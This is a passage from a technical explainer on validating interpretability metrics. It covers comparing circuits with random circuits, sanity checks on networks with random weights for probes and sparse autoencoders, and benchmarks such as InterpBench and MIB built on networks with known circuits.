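| Greater-than | 0.07 | Fail | Below 0.001 | Fail | Fail |
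| Docstring | 0.10 | Fail | 0.01 | Fail | Pass in the main text, fail in the appendix |

The original version of this table uses ticks and crosses. A tick must mean that the circuit passed the test, although the caption says it means a rejected null hypothesis. The null hypotheses describe the ideal circuit, and rejecting them leads to conclusions that Shi and colleagues call non-equivalence, non-independence and non-minimality. The compiled circuits have a tick for independence with a p-value of 1.000, which is too high to reject the null hypothesis.

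The definitions do not determine whether the docstring circuit passes the minimality test. The main text counts it as a pass, but the appendix lists only the induction and Tracr circuits as minimal and reports that fewer than half of the docstring edges differ significantly from random ones. According to the main text, removing the random edges used for comparison had almost no effect in this small network, so an edge can count as necessary even if its own effect is tiny.

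A pass is also weaker evidence than it looks, because a test with too little data rarely rejects anything. Shi and colleagues did not study how often the equivalence and independence tests miss a real departure from the ideal. The induction circuit passed the independence test on a dataset of only 40 sequences. Its measured dependence was 0.001, the same to three decimals as for the IOI and docstring circuits, which failed.

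### Sufficiency: beating 96 random circuits out of 100

No circuit from a trained network passed all three tests, so Shi and colleagues also designed two tests that are more flexible. These compare the circuit with random circuits instead of an ideal. The null hypothesis is now that the circuit is not special, so a circuit passes if the test rejects that hypothesis.

For sufficiency, they measured faithfulness as the squared difference between the circuit's score and the model's, averaged over prompts, so lower is better. The null hypothesis is

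P(circuit is more faithful than a random circuit) ≤ q*

with q* = 0.9. They drew 100 random circuits and used a significance level of 0.05. If the true probability is exactly 0.9, the number of wins follows a binomial distribution with a mean of 90 and a standard deviation of 3. The chance of 95 or more wins is then 0.058, which is just too high, and the chance of 96 or more is 0.024. The circuit therefore has to beat at least 96 of the 100.

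The rank p-value happens to give the same cutoff, since four random circuits that do at least as well give 5/101, or just under 0.05. But a low rank p-value is only evidence that the circuit isn't another random draw, while the binomial test supports the stronger claim that it beats more than 90% of all possible random circuits. Raising q* to 0.99 makes the claim stronger still and requires more draws. Even 100 wins out of 100 would then give a p-value of 0.37, and the researcher would need at least 299 draws to get below 0.05.

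Shi and colleagues made the test harder by making the random circuits larger. The IOI and greater-than circuits were significantly more faithful than random circuits with 90% of the model's edges. The induction and docstring circuits outperformed random circuits with 30% of the edges.

The 90% figure is less impressive than it sounds. Suppose a circuit has 100 edges and a random circuit includes each of them with probability 0.9. The random circuit will include all 100 only about once in 38,000 draws, and on average it will lack ten. If some of those ten are essential, the random circuit fails even though it contains nearly the whole model. A random circuit is more likely to include every edge of a small circuit, so the size at which random circuits match the tested circuit's performance depends partly on how many edges the tested circuit has.

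For this reason, Shi and colleagues also plotted the probability that a random circuit contains the whole tested circuit. If the tested circuit is the mechanism, random circuits should match its faithfulness about as often as they contain it. The induction and docstring circuits had similar results in the sufficiency test, but the induction circuit did better in this comparison.

Passing the sufficiency test also doesn't mean that a circuit needs all its edges. The greater-than and IOI circuits both beat random circuits many times their size. Shi and colleagues then removed edges from each circuit in order, starting with those with the smallest effect. They could remove about 50% of the greater-than circuit's edges and about 20% of the IOI circuit's with little change in faithfulness. The IOI circuit's faithfulness also went up and down as they removed edges, probably because some of its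 heads, such as the negative name movers, make the right answer less likely.

### Partial necessity and a problem with knockouts

The partial necessity test compares the damage from knocking out the circuit with the damage from knocking out a random one. The null hypothesis is

P(knocking out the circuit does more damage than knocking out a random circuit) ≤ q*

where damage means distance from the full model's score. The result depends on where the random circuits come from. When Shi and colleagues drew them from the complement, so that they shared no edges with the tested circuit, all four circuits from trained networks passed. When they drew random circuits of the same size from the whole model, the docstring circuit failed and the other three still passed.

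Random circuits drawn from the whole model can contain some of the tested circuit's edges. If a few of those edges are essential, removing them could do as much damage as removing the entire circuit. This is more likely in a small network like the docstring one, where a random circuit tends to share more edges with the tested one. The docstring circuit may therefore still be important even though it failed the test. The failure does show that its knockout score is not unusual for a circuit of its size in that network.

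When Shi and colleagues increased the size of the random circuits, they found a surprising result on the IOI and greater-than tasks, where knocking out the complete model did less damage than knocking out the circuit alone. This happened with resample ablation, which uses a corrupted prompt, but not with zero ablation.

This can happen in the IOI task, where the corrupted prompt replaces Mary and John with other names. If every component gets its activations from that prompt, the logit difference between Mary and John should be near zero, because neither name appears in it. If only the circuit gets those activations, the rest of the network is still processing Mary and John, and the two sets of signals can interact in ways that never occur in normal use. Suppose the intact model has a logit difference of 3.56 and this mixture has one of −0.5. The mixture's squared distance from the intact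 model is then 16.5, compared with 12.7 for a complete knockout with a logit difference of zero.

A high knockout score can therefore mean that the ablation pushed the output past the point of having no information, so the score doesn't measure what share of the mechanism the circuit contains. Shi and colleagues concluded that knockouts alone are not enough to judge a circuit, especially with corrupted prompts. Knockouts also failed to separate better discovery methods from worse ones in *Query Circuits* (2025), which looks for circuits behind a model's answers to individual prompts. The methods produced circuits of different faithfulness, but the circuits' complements were uniformly unfaithful.

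### How researchers have used random circuits since

Shi and colleagues' 2024 results cover no network larger than GPT-2 small. Comparisons with random circuits have since spread to other methods and larger models, usually in a simpler form. *Efficient Automated Circuit Discovery in Transformers using Contextual Decomposition* reports circuits that are 80% more faithful than random circuits of up to 60% of the model's size.

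*Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026), a study of how models represent the difference between living and non-living things, tested circuits in GPT-2 and three newer models with 3 to 4 billion parameters. At the size where each discovered circuit first reached 85% faithfulness, it scored 85.6 to 93.5 percentage points higher than a circuit of randomly sampled edges. Ablating the random edges also didn't cause damage comparable to ablating the discovered circuit. These gaps are very large, but the random circuits recovered little or none of the behaviour, as one would expect if randomly sampled edges don't form useful paths.

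Khadka (2026), in *MechRL*, made a random control part of a set of three checks. He used reinforcement learning to train a program that removes edges from GPT-2 small until a small, faithful circuit remains. Because the program's reward depended on faithfulness, it could have learned to produce circuits that score well without capturing the mechanism. Khadka therefore checked the circuits it found for seven behaviours that were not in its training:

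- Recovery: does the circuit contain the components that earlier researchers identified?
- Necessity: does the behaviour collapse when the circuit is ablated?
- Specificity: does a random subgraph of the same size fail to reproduce the behaviour?

He scored the second and third checks with a version of faithfulness in which 1 means the output distribution matches the full model's and 0 means it is no closer than with every edge cut. The random subgraphs scored 0.00 for all seven behaviours. The model without the circuit scored between −0.05 and 0.04. A negative score means that removing the circuit moved the output slightly further from the full model's than cutting every edge did. Shi and colleagues saw a much stronger form of this effect.

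The zeros for specificity show that not just any set of several hundred edges would work. They are weaker evidence of how good the circuits are, because Khadka reports one value per behaviour, without a spread across random draws, and a circuit with a faithfulness of 0.2 would also have scored higher.

The recovery check needs its own random baseline. Six of the seven behaviours had components to compare with, and each of their circuits contained all of those components or all but one. But these circuits have between 480 and 1,175 edges, and each head in GPT-2 small is at one end of more than 400 of the model's 32,000 edges. If a circuit counts as containing a head whenever one of its edges touches that head, a random set of 480 edges has a more than 99% chance of containing any given head. A random circuit would then be expected to recover nearly all the heads too.

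### Is beating random circuits too easy?

A common objection to all these comparisons is that random circuits are a weak baseline. A language model needs some edges for almost any task, and a random circuit will usually lack them. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* notes that the edge from the input to the first MLP layer is often crucial. A uniform draw of 1,000 edges from GPT-2 small includes that edge about 3% of the time. A circuit could outperform nearly all such draws because it contains a few edges that almost every task needs, even if the rest of it has little to do with the task under study.

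A model can also have several good circuits for the same task. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* found circuits that differed in structure, even within one model on one copying task, but were largely interchangeable in function. If several such circuits all beat random ones, a researcher cannot use the test to choose between them. This is not necessarily a fault in the test, but it limits what a researcher can infer about the particular edges in a circuit that passes.

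Shi and colleagues respond that researchers can choose a harder reference distribution. Besides making the random circuits larger, researchers could require each one to include the edges that every task needs, such as the edge into the first MLP layer. The tested circuit would then have to outperform the random circuits through its remaining edges.

Khadka also ran a much harder control than his random subgraphs. His program started from the 3,000 edges with the highest scores from attribution patching with integrated gradients. For each circuit it found, he built a comparison circuit from the same number of top-ranked edges. His circuits were at least as faithful as the comparison circuits on nine of ten behaviours. The exception was subject-verb agreement, until he trained the program further on it. Between 30% and 50% of the edges in his circuits ranked too low to be in the comparison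 circuits, and deleting them reduced faithfulness on nine of the ten behaviours. These results are better evidence for the choice of edges than the zeros from random subgraphs, and they also show that the attribution metric ranked some useful edges too low.

Random subsets of those 3,000 edges would be another demanding control. Khadka observes that any sufficiently large subgraph of these edges reaches the faithfulness target, so comparing a circuit with random subsets would show how much of its success comes from the initial filtering.

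How the researcher runs the circuits can also change how hard it is to beat random ones. Many studies keep every outgoing edge of each component that has at least one outgoing edge in the circuit. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* found that this raised a circuit's apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points compared with keeping only the selected edges. Random circuits would benefit too, because several hundred random edges start from most of the components in GPT-2 small. Keeping all the outgoing edges of those components would restore most of the model, and even a good circuit might not score higher than that.

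A researcher could also try several of the many possible reference distributions and report only the one that the circuit beats. Shi and colleagues warn about this kind of misuse. As with random sets of heads, it helps to choose the reference distributions before seeing any scores and to report the harder comparisons that the circuit fails.

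## Running the metric on a network with random weights

Random circuits in GPT-2 small still consist of trained components, so beating them does not show that a score depends on anything the model learned. A researcher can test that by running the same metric on the same prompts in a model with the same architecture but random, untrained weights. If this model gets similar scores to the trained one, high scores are not evidence of a learned mechanism.

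The check became known through work on image classifiers. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) tested maps meant to highlight the pixels that mattered most to a classifier's decision. It found that such maps can still look plausible after the classifier's weights are randomized, as *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recounts.

Hewitt and Liang (2019) introduced a related control for probes, simple classifiers trained to read a property, such as a word's part of speech, from a network's activations. Their control tasks leave the network unchanged and randomise the labels, giving each word an arbitrary label that stays the same throughout the data. A probe can learn these labels only by memorising them. If it does nearly as well on them as on the real labels, its accuracy on the real task is weak evidence about the network.

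### What to randomise

Methods for removing what a model has learned differ in what they leave intact. In the table, embeddings are the vectors the model looks up for each token before the first layer, and a block is one layer's attention heads and MLP.

| Change to the network | What survives | Question the comparison answers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fresh initialisation of all weights | The architecture and the input text | Does a high score require any training? |
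| Weights shuffled within each layer, or redrawn with the same mean and variance | Also the typical size of the trained weights | Does the score depend on how the weights are arranged, or only on their size? |
| New weights everywhere except the embeddings | The trained vector for each token | Do the layers add anything to what the embeddings contain? |
| New weights in one block | Everything the other blocks learned | Does the score depend on what this block learned? |
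| Random rotation of the activations at one layer | Distances and angles between activation vectors | Does the score depend on individual neurons? |
| Partly trained checkpoint | Whatever the model has learned so far | Does the score rise when the behaviour appears? |

Fresh initialisation is often the easiest baseline to beat. Training usually changes the size of the weights, so a metric that grows with the size of the activations could separate a trained network from a freshly initialised one. Shuffling or redrawing the trained weights removes most of this difference.

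Rotating the activations is a useful test for metrics that score single neurons, because it can change their scores. It is not useful for linear probes, which should reach the same accuracy before and after because their weights can be rotated to match. If the rotated activations are also passed to the later layers, the model's behaviour breaks down too, because those layers can no longer use them properly.

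Re-initialising one block has a similar side effect. Later blocks then receive inputs unlike any they had in training, and their scores may fall for that reason alone.

### Probes on 100 random networks

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* turns the comparison into a hypothesis test:

1. Run the method on the trained network and record a statistic, such as a probe's accuracy or a circuit's faithfulness.
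2. Randomise the network many times and run the whole method again on each version.
3. Compute the rank p-value, with random networks in place of random sets.

This test is fair even when the metric was used to pick the circuit, unlike a comparison with random sets. The method searches both the trained network and each random network for their best circuits, so the search gives the trained network no advantage.

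Randomising all the weights limits dead-salmon artefacts. At a threshold of 0.05, a random network would still pass the test up to 5% of the time, so the paper's claim that no artefacts can remain is not strictly true.

The paper applies the test to three probing tasks, with 100 random networks for each. The first task uses BERT, an early language model from Google, and 1,000 sentences from film reviews. A linear probe at each layer predicts from the averaged activations whether a sentence is positive or negative. The probes on the trained BERT beat random guessing by a wide margin at every layer, but at no layer do their results differ significantly from those of probes on BERT with random weights.

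In the second task, the probes predict each word's part of speech. Only the middle layers of the trained BERT do significantly better than the random networks, and their advantage over those networks is much smaller than their advantage over a baseline that always guesses the most common label. With only 100 random networks, none of these results could stay significant after a Holm correction for BERT's 12 layers, so the size of the advantage is better evidence here.

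These results don't mean the other layers lack the information. A random network preserves much of the structure in its input. The word "terrible" starts from the same vector each time it appears, and that vector remains recognisable after several random layers, so a probe can learn that it usually signals a negative review. The paper makes this point about parts of speech and argues that the relevant measure is the trained network's gain over the random one.

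That gain can also be awkward to measure, as the third task shows. Probes predict the latitude and longitude of places from the activations of Pythia-160m, an open language model, on the places' names. The random networks keep the trained embeddings, which alone account for about 45% of the variance in the coordinates. This falls to about 38% after the random blocks. By the last layers the trained network is about 25 standard deviations ahead, but some of that lead exists only because the random blocks lost information. To find out what the trained blocks added, a researcher should also compare them with the embeddings.

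### Sparse autoencoders on random networks

A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to rewrite each activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Its encoder determines which dictionary entries, called latents, are active and how strongly, and its decoder stores each latent's direction.

Researchers hope that each latent stands for a concept the model uses. There are often tens of thousands of latents, so they usually leave the descriptions to a language model:

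1. The language model reads excerpts that strongly activate a latent and writes a short description of what they share.
2. It then gets the description and other excerpts with some words marked. In some of these the marked words activate the latent, and in others they do not.
3. The score is the AUROC for telling the two apart.

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained autoencoders on the residual streams of Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. Each dictionary had 64 times as many latents as the activation vector had entries, with 32 latents active at a time. They scored 100 latents per autoencoder and compared five versions of each model:

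- the trained model
- the same model at step 0, before any training
- a model with every weight matrix redrawn from Gaussian noise with that matrix's own mean and variance
- the same, but with the trained embeddings left in place
- a control, in which the trained model receives a fresh random vector for each token, so that the same word never has the same vector twice

In the 6.9-billion-parameter model, the trained version and the three random ones had overlapping curves, while the control was near chance. Measures of the autoencoders' reconstruction accuracy were also broadly similar for all versions except the control. The random versions of the smallest models got lower interpretability scores than those of the largest. Heap and colleagues repeated some of the experiments with ten times as much training data for the autoencoders and got similar results.

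The step-0 models differed more from the trained models than the redrawn models did. Heap and colleagues suggest this is because redrawing preserves the size of the weights. A researcher who used only step-0 models might therefore have overestimated how well these metrics detect learning.

The latents themselves were less alike than their scores. In the random networks most responded to one token or a few. One in layer 12 responded to "small" and one in layer 20 to "Stark". Heap and colleagues measured this with the entropy of each latent's activation across tokens,

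H = −Σ p(t) log p(t)

where p(t) is the share of the latent's total activation that falls on token t. H is zero for a latent that responds to a single token and grows as the activation spreads over more of them. In trained models the average entropy rose from layer to layer, as one would expect if later layers represent more abstract things. In random models it stayed low.

Entropy alone would be a poor replacement for the interpretability score, because the control, whose latents respond to noise, had high entropy throughout. Considering entropy and the score together reveals a difference between random and trained networks that averaging the scores hides. In random networks, high-entropy latents tended to be hard to describe. Trained networks also had high-entropy latents with high scores, which responded to many different tokens in a way that a description could capture.

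### Why random networks look interpretable

Heap and colleagues offer two explanations. The first is that the sparse structure is already in the text. Suppose an input vector x is a combination of a few active features z, plus noise:

x = Dz + noise

A random layer that multiplies x by a matrix W gives

Wx = (WD)z + W · noise

The same few features are active in Wx as in x, but their directions are different. An autoencoder that could find them in x can often find them in Wx too.

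The second explanation is that random layers create or amplify sparse structure. Heap and colleagues passed two kinds of artificial data, one with sparse features and one of Gaussian noise, through a two-layer MLP with random weights. Before the MLP, autoencoders could represent the sparse data with much less activity than the noise. After it, the difference was small, which suggests that the MLP makes its output fairly sparse whatever the input. They leave open which explanation matters more in transformers.

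Trained and random networks do not always score alike. Heap and colleagues cite Bricken and colleagues (2023), whose interpretability scores separated trained one-layer transformers from random ones, and Karvonen and colleagues (2024), whose autoencoders extracted much more meaningful structure from trained chess models than from random ones. Heap and colleagues suggest that chess differs from text because a useful chess concept, such as a knight attacking two pieces at once, need not be rare. In text, a concept is often tied to a rare word, so an autoencoder can find something interpretable even in a random network.

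One can also defend the score itself, since a latent that responds only to "small" is easy to describe and should score high. Heap and colleagues similarly note that a random network still performs a simple computation, preserving or amplifying the structure of its input, which the autoencoder may describe faithfully. On this view, a high average score is not evidence that the model learned the features. Heap and colleagues do not claim that autoencoders find nothing more in trained models than in random ones.

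### Randomising the autoencoder instead

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the trained language model and randomised parts of the autoencoder. This tests whether the metrics depend on what the autoencoder learned. They built three baselines:

- In the frozen decoder, the directions are random and never change, but the encoder learns as usual.
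- In the soft-frozen decoder, each direction can move during training but must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point.
- In the frozen encoder, the patterns that activate each latent are random, and only the activation thresholds and the decoder can learn.

In their headline comparison, the baselines score 0.87 on interpretability against 0.90 for full training, 0.69 against 0.72 on sparse probing, and 0.73 against 0.72 on causal editing. The interpretability score again uses a language model's descriptions, but is reported as plain accuracy. Sparse probing picks the single latent that best separates examples of a concept, such as positive reviews, from other text, and measures how well a classifier performs using only that latent.

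Causal editing swaps latents between two subjects. If latents from "Tokyo" replace those from "Paris", the model's output should place Paris in Japan but still give French as its language. The score averages how well the edit makes the intended change and how well it preserves everything else.

The baseline figures do not all come from the same baseline. Korznikov and colleagues report these results for one common type of autoencoder on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, a Google model, with 160 latents active at a time:

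| Autoencoder | Explained variance | Probing with one latent | Probing with five latents | Causal editing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.849 | 0.720 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.797 | 0.554 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.723 | 0.728 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.731 | 0.641 |

The 0.69 for probing is the frozen decoder's score, but the 0.73 for editing is the soft-frozen decoder's. The frozen decoder's editing score is much lower than 0.73. An edit that changed nothing would fail to move Paris but preserve everything else, which should give a score of about 0.5. The frozen decoder scores 0.05 above that baseline, and the fully trained autoencoder scores 0.22 above it.

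The probing result casts more doubt on the metric. Korznikov and colleagues attribute it to the size of the dictionary. Among its 73,728 latents, some will track any given concept by chance, and the probe picks the best one.

The soft-frozen decoder can still learn a lot, even though its directions must stay close to their random starting points. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that the chance of any of its directions starting with a cosine of at least 0.8 to a given feature is less than 1 in 10³¹⁵, but a direction does not have to be that close to be useful. A vector that keeps a cosine of 0.8 with its starting point can still reach a cosine of about 0.6 with almost any other direction, whereas two random directions in this model's 2,304 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.02.

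A stricter limit answers part of this objection. With a minimum cosine similarity of 0.95, directions can still reach a cosine similarity of about 0.3 with a chosen feature, and the scores fall only to 0.637 for probing and 0.681 for editing. But the encoder is still trained in every version of the soft-frozen decoder, and it largely determines when a latent is active and therefore how it is described. When Korznikov and colleagues froze the encoder, only about 30% of latents had an interpretability score above 0.7.

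The metrics therefore do depend on what the autoencoder learned. Across two layers of Gemma and one of Llama-3-8B, fully trained autoencoders did significantly better than the frozen versions in all 30 comparisons of explained variance, 21 of 30 for probing with one latent, and 20 of 30 for editing. But many of the differences are small, so a modest improvement in one of these scores is weak evidence that a new autoencoder has found better features.

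Even explained variance, which separated the versions most clearly, can be high when the features are wrong. Korznikov and colleagues generated artificial activations from 3,200 known directions, some active far more often than others. All four types of autoencoder they tested explained about 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7% to 9% of the directions, mainly those active most often.

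### Causal abstraction can fit a random network

Tests that use interventions have the same problem. In causal abstraction, the researcher writes a short algorithm, such as "find the repeated name, then output the other one", and looks for parts of the network's activations that correspond to its variables. The researcher then tests this match with an interchange intervention, a form of activation patching that patches in only the part of the activations that supposedly holds a variable, such as the repeated name, and checks whether the output changes as the algorithm predicts. Interchange-intervention accuracy is the share of correct predictions. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* reports that *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proved that existing causal abstraction methods can in general produce explanations of this kind for random networks.

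A network with random weights can score well on the metric because the researcher has to learn the alignment map, which is the correspondence between activations and variables. A random network usually gives different prompts different activations. If the map is flexible enough, it can compute from these activations which name is repeated, and training can then find a change in the activations that produces the predicted output. The computation described in the explanation then happens in the map rather than in the network.

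A researcher can limit this by allowing only simple maps, such as linear ones. It also helps to fit the same kind of map, with the same amount of training, to random networks. High accuracy on the trained network is much better evidence if accuracy on the random networks is far lower.

### When the network cannot do the task

Most circuit metrics are difficult to apply to a random network because they measure task performance, and a random network cannot perform the task. Faithfulness, for example, divides by m(full) − m(empty), the difference in performance between the intact network and the fully ablated one. On the indirect object identification (IOI) task, a random network does not systematically favor the correct name, so both values, and therefore their difference, will be near zero over a balanced set of prompts.

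Suppose the intact random network has an average logit difference of 0.02 and the ablated one 0.01. A circuit with a logit difference of 0.05 then has a faithfulness of (0.05 − 0.01) / (0.02 − 0.01) = 4, and one with −0.01 has a faithfulness of −2. Both scores are the result of dividing noise by the very small difference between the intact and ablated networks.

Such values can make a test too strict or too lenient. If higher faithfulness counts as better, a few random networks with a value of 4 will outrank a good circuit with 0.9. If the test uses the distance from 1, almost no random network will be close, so even a poor circuit in the trained network will pass. Heap and colleagues had the same problem with a score that compares the rise in a model's prediction error under the autoencoder's reconstruction with the rise under zero ablation. They concluded that the score only makes sense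 for the trained model, because a random network predicts badly with or without the reconstruction.

The simplest remedy is to report the raw, undivided change in logit difference for both networks. It should be large in the trained network and near zero in the random one. But this test is easy to pass, since almost any effect on the right answer will be larger in a network that gets the answer right.

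Another option is a measure that needs no right answer, such as the KL divergence, which Conmy and colleagues use to compare the circuit's whole output distribution with the model's. It is zero when the two are identical. Their algorithm goes through the network's edges and removes each one if doing so raises the divergence by less than a fixed threshold. If a random network's output barely depends on the names, the algorithm should remove nearly every edge, which is correct. If the output does depend on them, the algorithm may return a circuit that carries this dependence but has nothing to do with solving the task.

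For metrics that rank components, the researcher can compare rankings instead of performance. The researcher scores every head in the trained network and in several networks with redrawn weights, then checks how strongly the scores correlate. If the same heads rank highest in all of them, the metric is mostly measuring their position in the architecture. The layer number, which reached an AUROC of 0.68 on the IOI circuit, would fail this check because each head's score stays the same when the weights change.

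## Testing on networks built with a known circuit

Researchers can test a metric on a network they have built to contain a particular circuit. This is the opposite of testing it on a network with random weights, which contains no learned mechanism to find. Because the researchers know which components belong to the circuit, they can compare the metric's scores with the right answer instead of judging them by how well the resulting circuit performs. It is hard to ensure that the network uses the intended circuit while keeping the network similar enough to ordinary ones for the results to apply to them.

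### Compiling a program into weights

The most direct way to build a network with a known circuit is to write its weights without any training. Tracr, the compiler that produced two of the circuits Shi and colleagues tested, does this for programs in RASP, a small language whose operations match what attention heads and MLP layers can compute. The steps of the program become particular heads and MLP layers, so the program determines the circuit.

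Tracr networks look very little like trained ones. Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024), in *INTERPBENCH*, note that most of their weights and activations are zero and that they use only a small part of their vectors for the task. A metric could do well on these networks just by ignoring components that output nothing. Trained networks are also thought to store more features than their vectors have dimensions, which makes the features overlap. Features never overlap in a Tracr network. Tracr's developers tried compressing the residual stream to make the networks more realistic, but the components that output nothing before compression still output nothing afterward.

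### Training a network to follow a program

Interchange intervention training starts from an ordinary network and trains it to work through the same intermediate steps as a program:

1. Decide which components of the network should correspond to each variable in the program.
2. Pick two inputs, a base and a source.
3. Run the program on the base, but give one variable the value it has on the source.
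4. Run the network on the base, but give the corresponding components their activations from the source.
5. Adjust the weights to bring the network's output closer to the program's.

Step 4 is resample ablation, used here for training rather than measurement. A second penalty on runs without a swap trains the network to give the right answers too.

The weakness of this method is that step 4 only ever changes components that correspond to a variable. Gupta and colleagues illustrate the problem with a program that computes 3x + 2 and a network of three nodes, only one of which should be in the circuit. Suppose the network adds up the outputs of its nodes, and training has produced the following (the values are invented):

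| Node | Output |
| --- | --- |
| A, in the circuit | 3x |
| B, outside the circuit | x + 2 |
| C, outside the circuit | −x |

The sum is 3x + 2, so the network's output is correct for every x. The network also passes the swap test. If the base is x = 1 and the source is x = 4, swapping A gives 12 + 3 − 1 = 14, which is the program's output for x = 4. But B and C also depend on x, and their effects cancel in the sum. Swapping B alone gives 3 + 6 − 1 = 8 instead of 5. A high score for B would therefore be correct, but a benchmark based on the intended circuit would count it as an error.

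Strict interchange intervention training, which Gupta and colleagues introduced, adds a penalty for this. It picks a component U outside the circuit, replaces its activation on the base b with its activation on the source s, and penalises any departure from the correct output for the base:

strictness loss = sum over pairs (b, s) of Loss(correct output for b, network's output on b with U taken from s)

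In the example, B and C would have to stop responding to x. B could still output 2 every time, because swapping one 2 for another changes nothing. The strict version therefore stops components outside the circuit from carrying information about the input, but they can still contribute a constant. The restriction holds only for inputs like those in the training data.

### The InterpBench networks

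InterpBench is a collection of 86 small transformers that Gupta and colleagues trained in this way. Of these, 85 follow Tracr programs and one follows a simplified circuit for indirect object identification (IOI). The main evaluation used 16 of the Tracr-based networks.

The Tracr network serves as the program, and each of its heads corresponds to a randomly chosen head in the same layer of the new network. The new networks have up to four heads per layer, whereas Tracr usually produces one or two, leaving spare heads that should not affect the output. Training of the 16 main networks continued until, on validation data, the network always matched the program when both had the same variable swapped, and its output never changed when a component outside the circuit was swapped.

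Gupta and colleagues then measured each component's effect as the share of cases in which resample-ablating it changed the network's output. For numerical outputs, they counted only changes of 0.05 or more. Components in the circuit had large effects and those outside it had very small ones, much as in the original Tracr networks. When they repeated the training without the strictness loss, several components outside the circuit had large effects, as B and C do in the example.

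They also used a measure that responds to smaller changes in the output probabilities. It is 0 if ablating a component does no damage, and 1 if the ablation does as much damage as running the whole network on the other input. This measure still clearly separated the two groups of components, but its values varied more because training optimised the answers rather than the full probabilities.

The separation between circuit components and outside components depends on the kind of ablation. With mean ablation, only circuit components had an effect, but with zero ablation, some outside components did too. Constant outputs could explain this. If an outside component always outputs 2, its mean is also 2, so mean ablation changes nothing, but zero ablation lowers the total by 2. Gupta and colleagues accept that the intended circuits may not be entirely true, but note that many researchers consider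 zero ablation unreliable. A metric based on zero ablation could score worse on these networks because it detects a real contribution.

Gupta and colleagues checked how realistic the InterpBench networks are by comparing them with networks trained on the same tasks in the ordinary way. They ran a circuit discovery algorithm on each network, mean-ablated the components it rejected, and recorded the remaining accuracy at a range of thresholds. In 11 randomly selected cases, the InterpBench accuracies correlated more strongly with those of the ordinary networks than the Tracr accuracies did. The distribution of InterpBench weights in the one layer they plotted was also much closer to that of an ordinary network.

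### Five discovery methods on 16 networks

Gupta and colleagues used the 16 networks to compare five ways of finding a circuit:

- ACDC, the edge-removal algorithm of Conmy and colleagues
- subnetwork probing on nodes, which trains a mask that keeps as few components as possible while preserving the behaviour
- the same method with a mask over edges
- edge attribution patching
- edge attribution patching with integrated gradients

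They scored each method by its AUROC over edges. ACDC did significantly better than node-level subnetwork probing, with a p-value of about 0.0004. The effect size was 0.742, meaning that a randomly chosen ACDC score has about a 74% chance of being higher than a randomly chosen subnetwork probing score, with ties counted as half. Earlier comparisons on circuits mapped by hand had found little difference between the two methods.

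The reported p-value probably overstates the evidence. With one score per network for each method and few ties, the same test would give a p-value of about 0.02 for an effect of this size. The reported value may therefore come from a test on several scores per network, which are not independent.

Plain edge attribution patching did poorly, while the version with integrated gradients was statistically indistinguishable from ACDC. Gupta and colleagues take this to mean that the two are equally good on these tasks, but a test on 16 networks can easily miss a moderate difference. The version with integrated gradients was also indistinguishable from edge-level subnetwork probing, even though ACDC did better than subnetwork probing. The ranking also varied between networks, and on one network ACDC did worse than every method except plain edge attribution patching.

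Part of ACDC's lead over plain attribution patching and subnetwork probing could come from how the networks were trained. Gupta and colleagues found that the gradients in their networks were very small, possibly because training continued until both accuracies reached 100%. Methods that rely on gradients at a single point would do badly on such networks even if they work well on ordinary ones.

### Scoring methods when the circuit is unknown

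The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB) of Mueller and colleagues includes both a network with a known circuit and ordinary language models. The researchers trained the first network, which has 6 layers of 4 heads each, on IOI with the strict method. The ordinary models have no list of correct edges, so MIB uses faithfulness instead of AUROC for them.

A faithfulness score for one circuit depends heavily on how many edges the researcher keeps. MIB avoids choosing a size by building a series of circuits from the same ranking, with 0.1%, 0.2%, 0.5%, 1%, 2%, 5%, 10%, 20%, 50% and 100% of the network's edges. It then computes two areas from the curve of faithfulness f against the share of edges k:

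CPR = area under f(k), for k from 0 to 1

CMD = area under |1 − f(k)|, for k from 0 to 1

The integrated circuit performance ratio (CPR) is meant for finding components that help the model do the task, and higher is better. The integrated circuit-model distance (CMD) is meant for finding every component with a strong effect, including those that make the right answer less likely, and 0 is best. Mueller and colleagues build the circuits for CPR by adding edges from the highest signed score to the lowest, so harmful edges come last. For CMD, they add edges by absolute score, largest first.

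Suppose a method produces circuits with f = 0 at k = 0, 1.0 at k = 0.1, 1.4 at k = 0.2, 1.2 at k = 0.5 and 1.0 at k = 1. The trapezoidal rule multiplies the width of each interval by the average of the values at its two ends:

| Interval of k | Width | Average f | Added to CPR | Average distance of f from 1 | Added to CMD |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 to 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.5 | 0.05 |
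| 0.1 to 0.2 | 0.1 | 1.2 | 0.12 | 0.2 | 0.02 |
| 0.2 to 0.5 | 0.3 | 1.3 | 0.39 | 0.3 | 0.09 |
| 0.5 to 1 | 0.5 | 1.1 | 0.55 | 0.1 | 0.05 |
| Total | 1 | | 1.11 | | 0.21 |

Most of the circuits favor the right answer more strongly than the full model does, which raises CPR above 1 and makes CMD worse. A method whose circuits matched the model at almost every size would have a CPR near 1 and a CMD near 0.

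Large circuits dominate both areas because half of the horizontal axis lies between 50% and 100% of the edges. For example, a method whose circuits recover nothing at 0.5% of the edges and match the model from 1% upwards has a CMD of about 0.008. A second method that recovers nothing at 5% and matches the model only from 10% upwards needs a circuit ten times as large, but its CMD is still only 0.075.

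### The random baseline and the best methods

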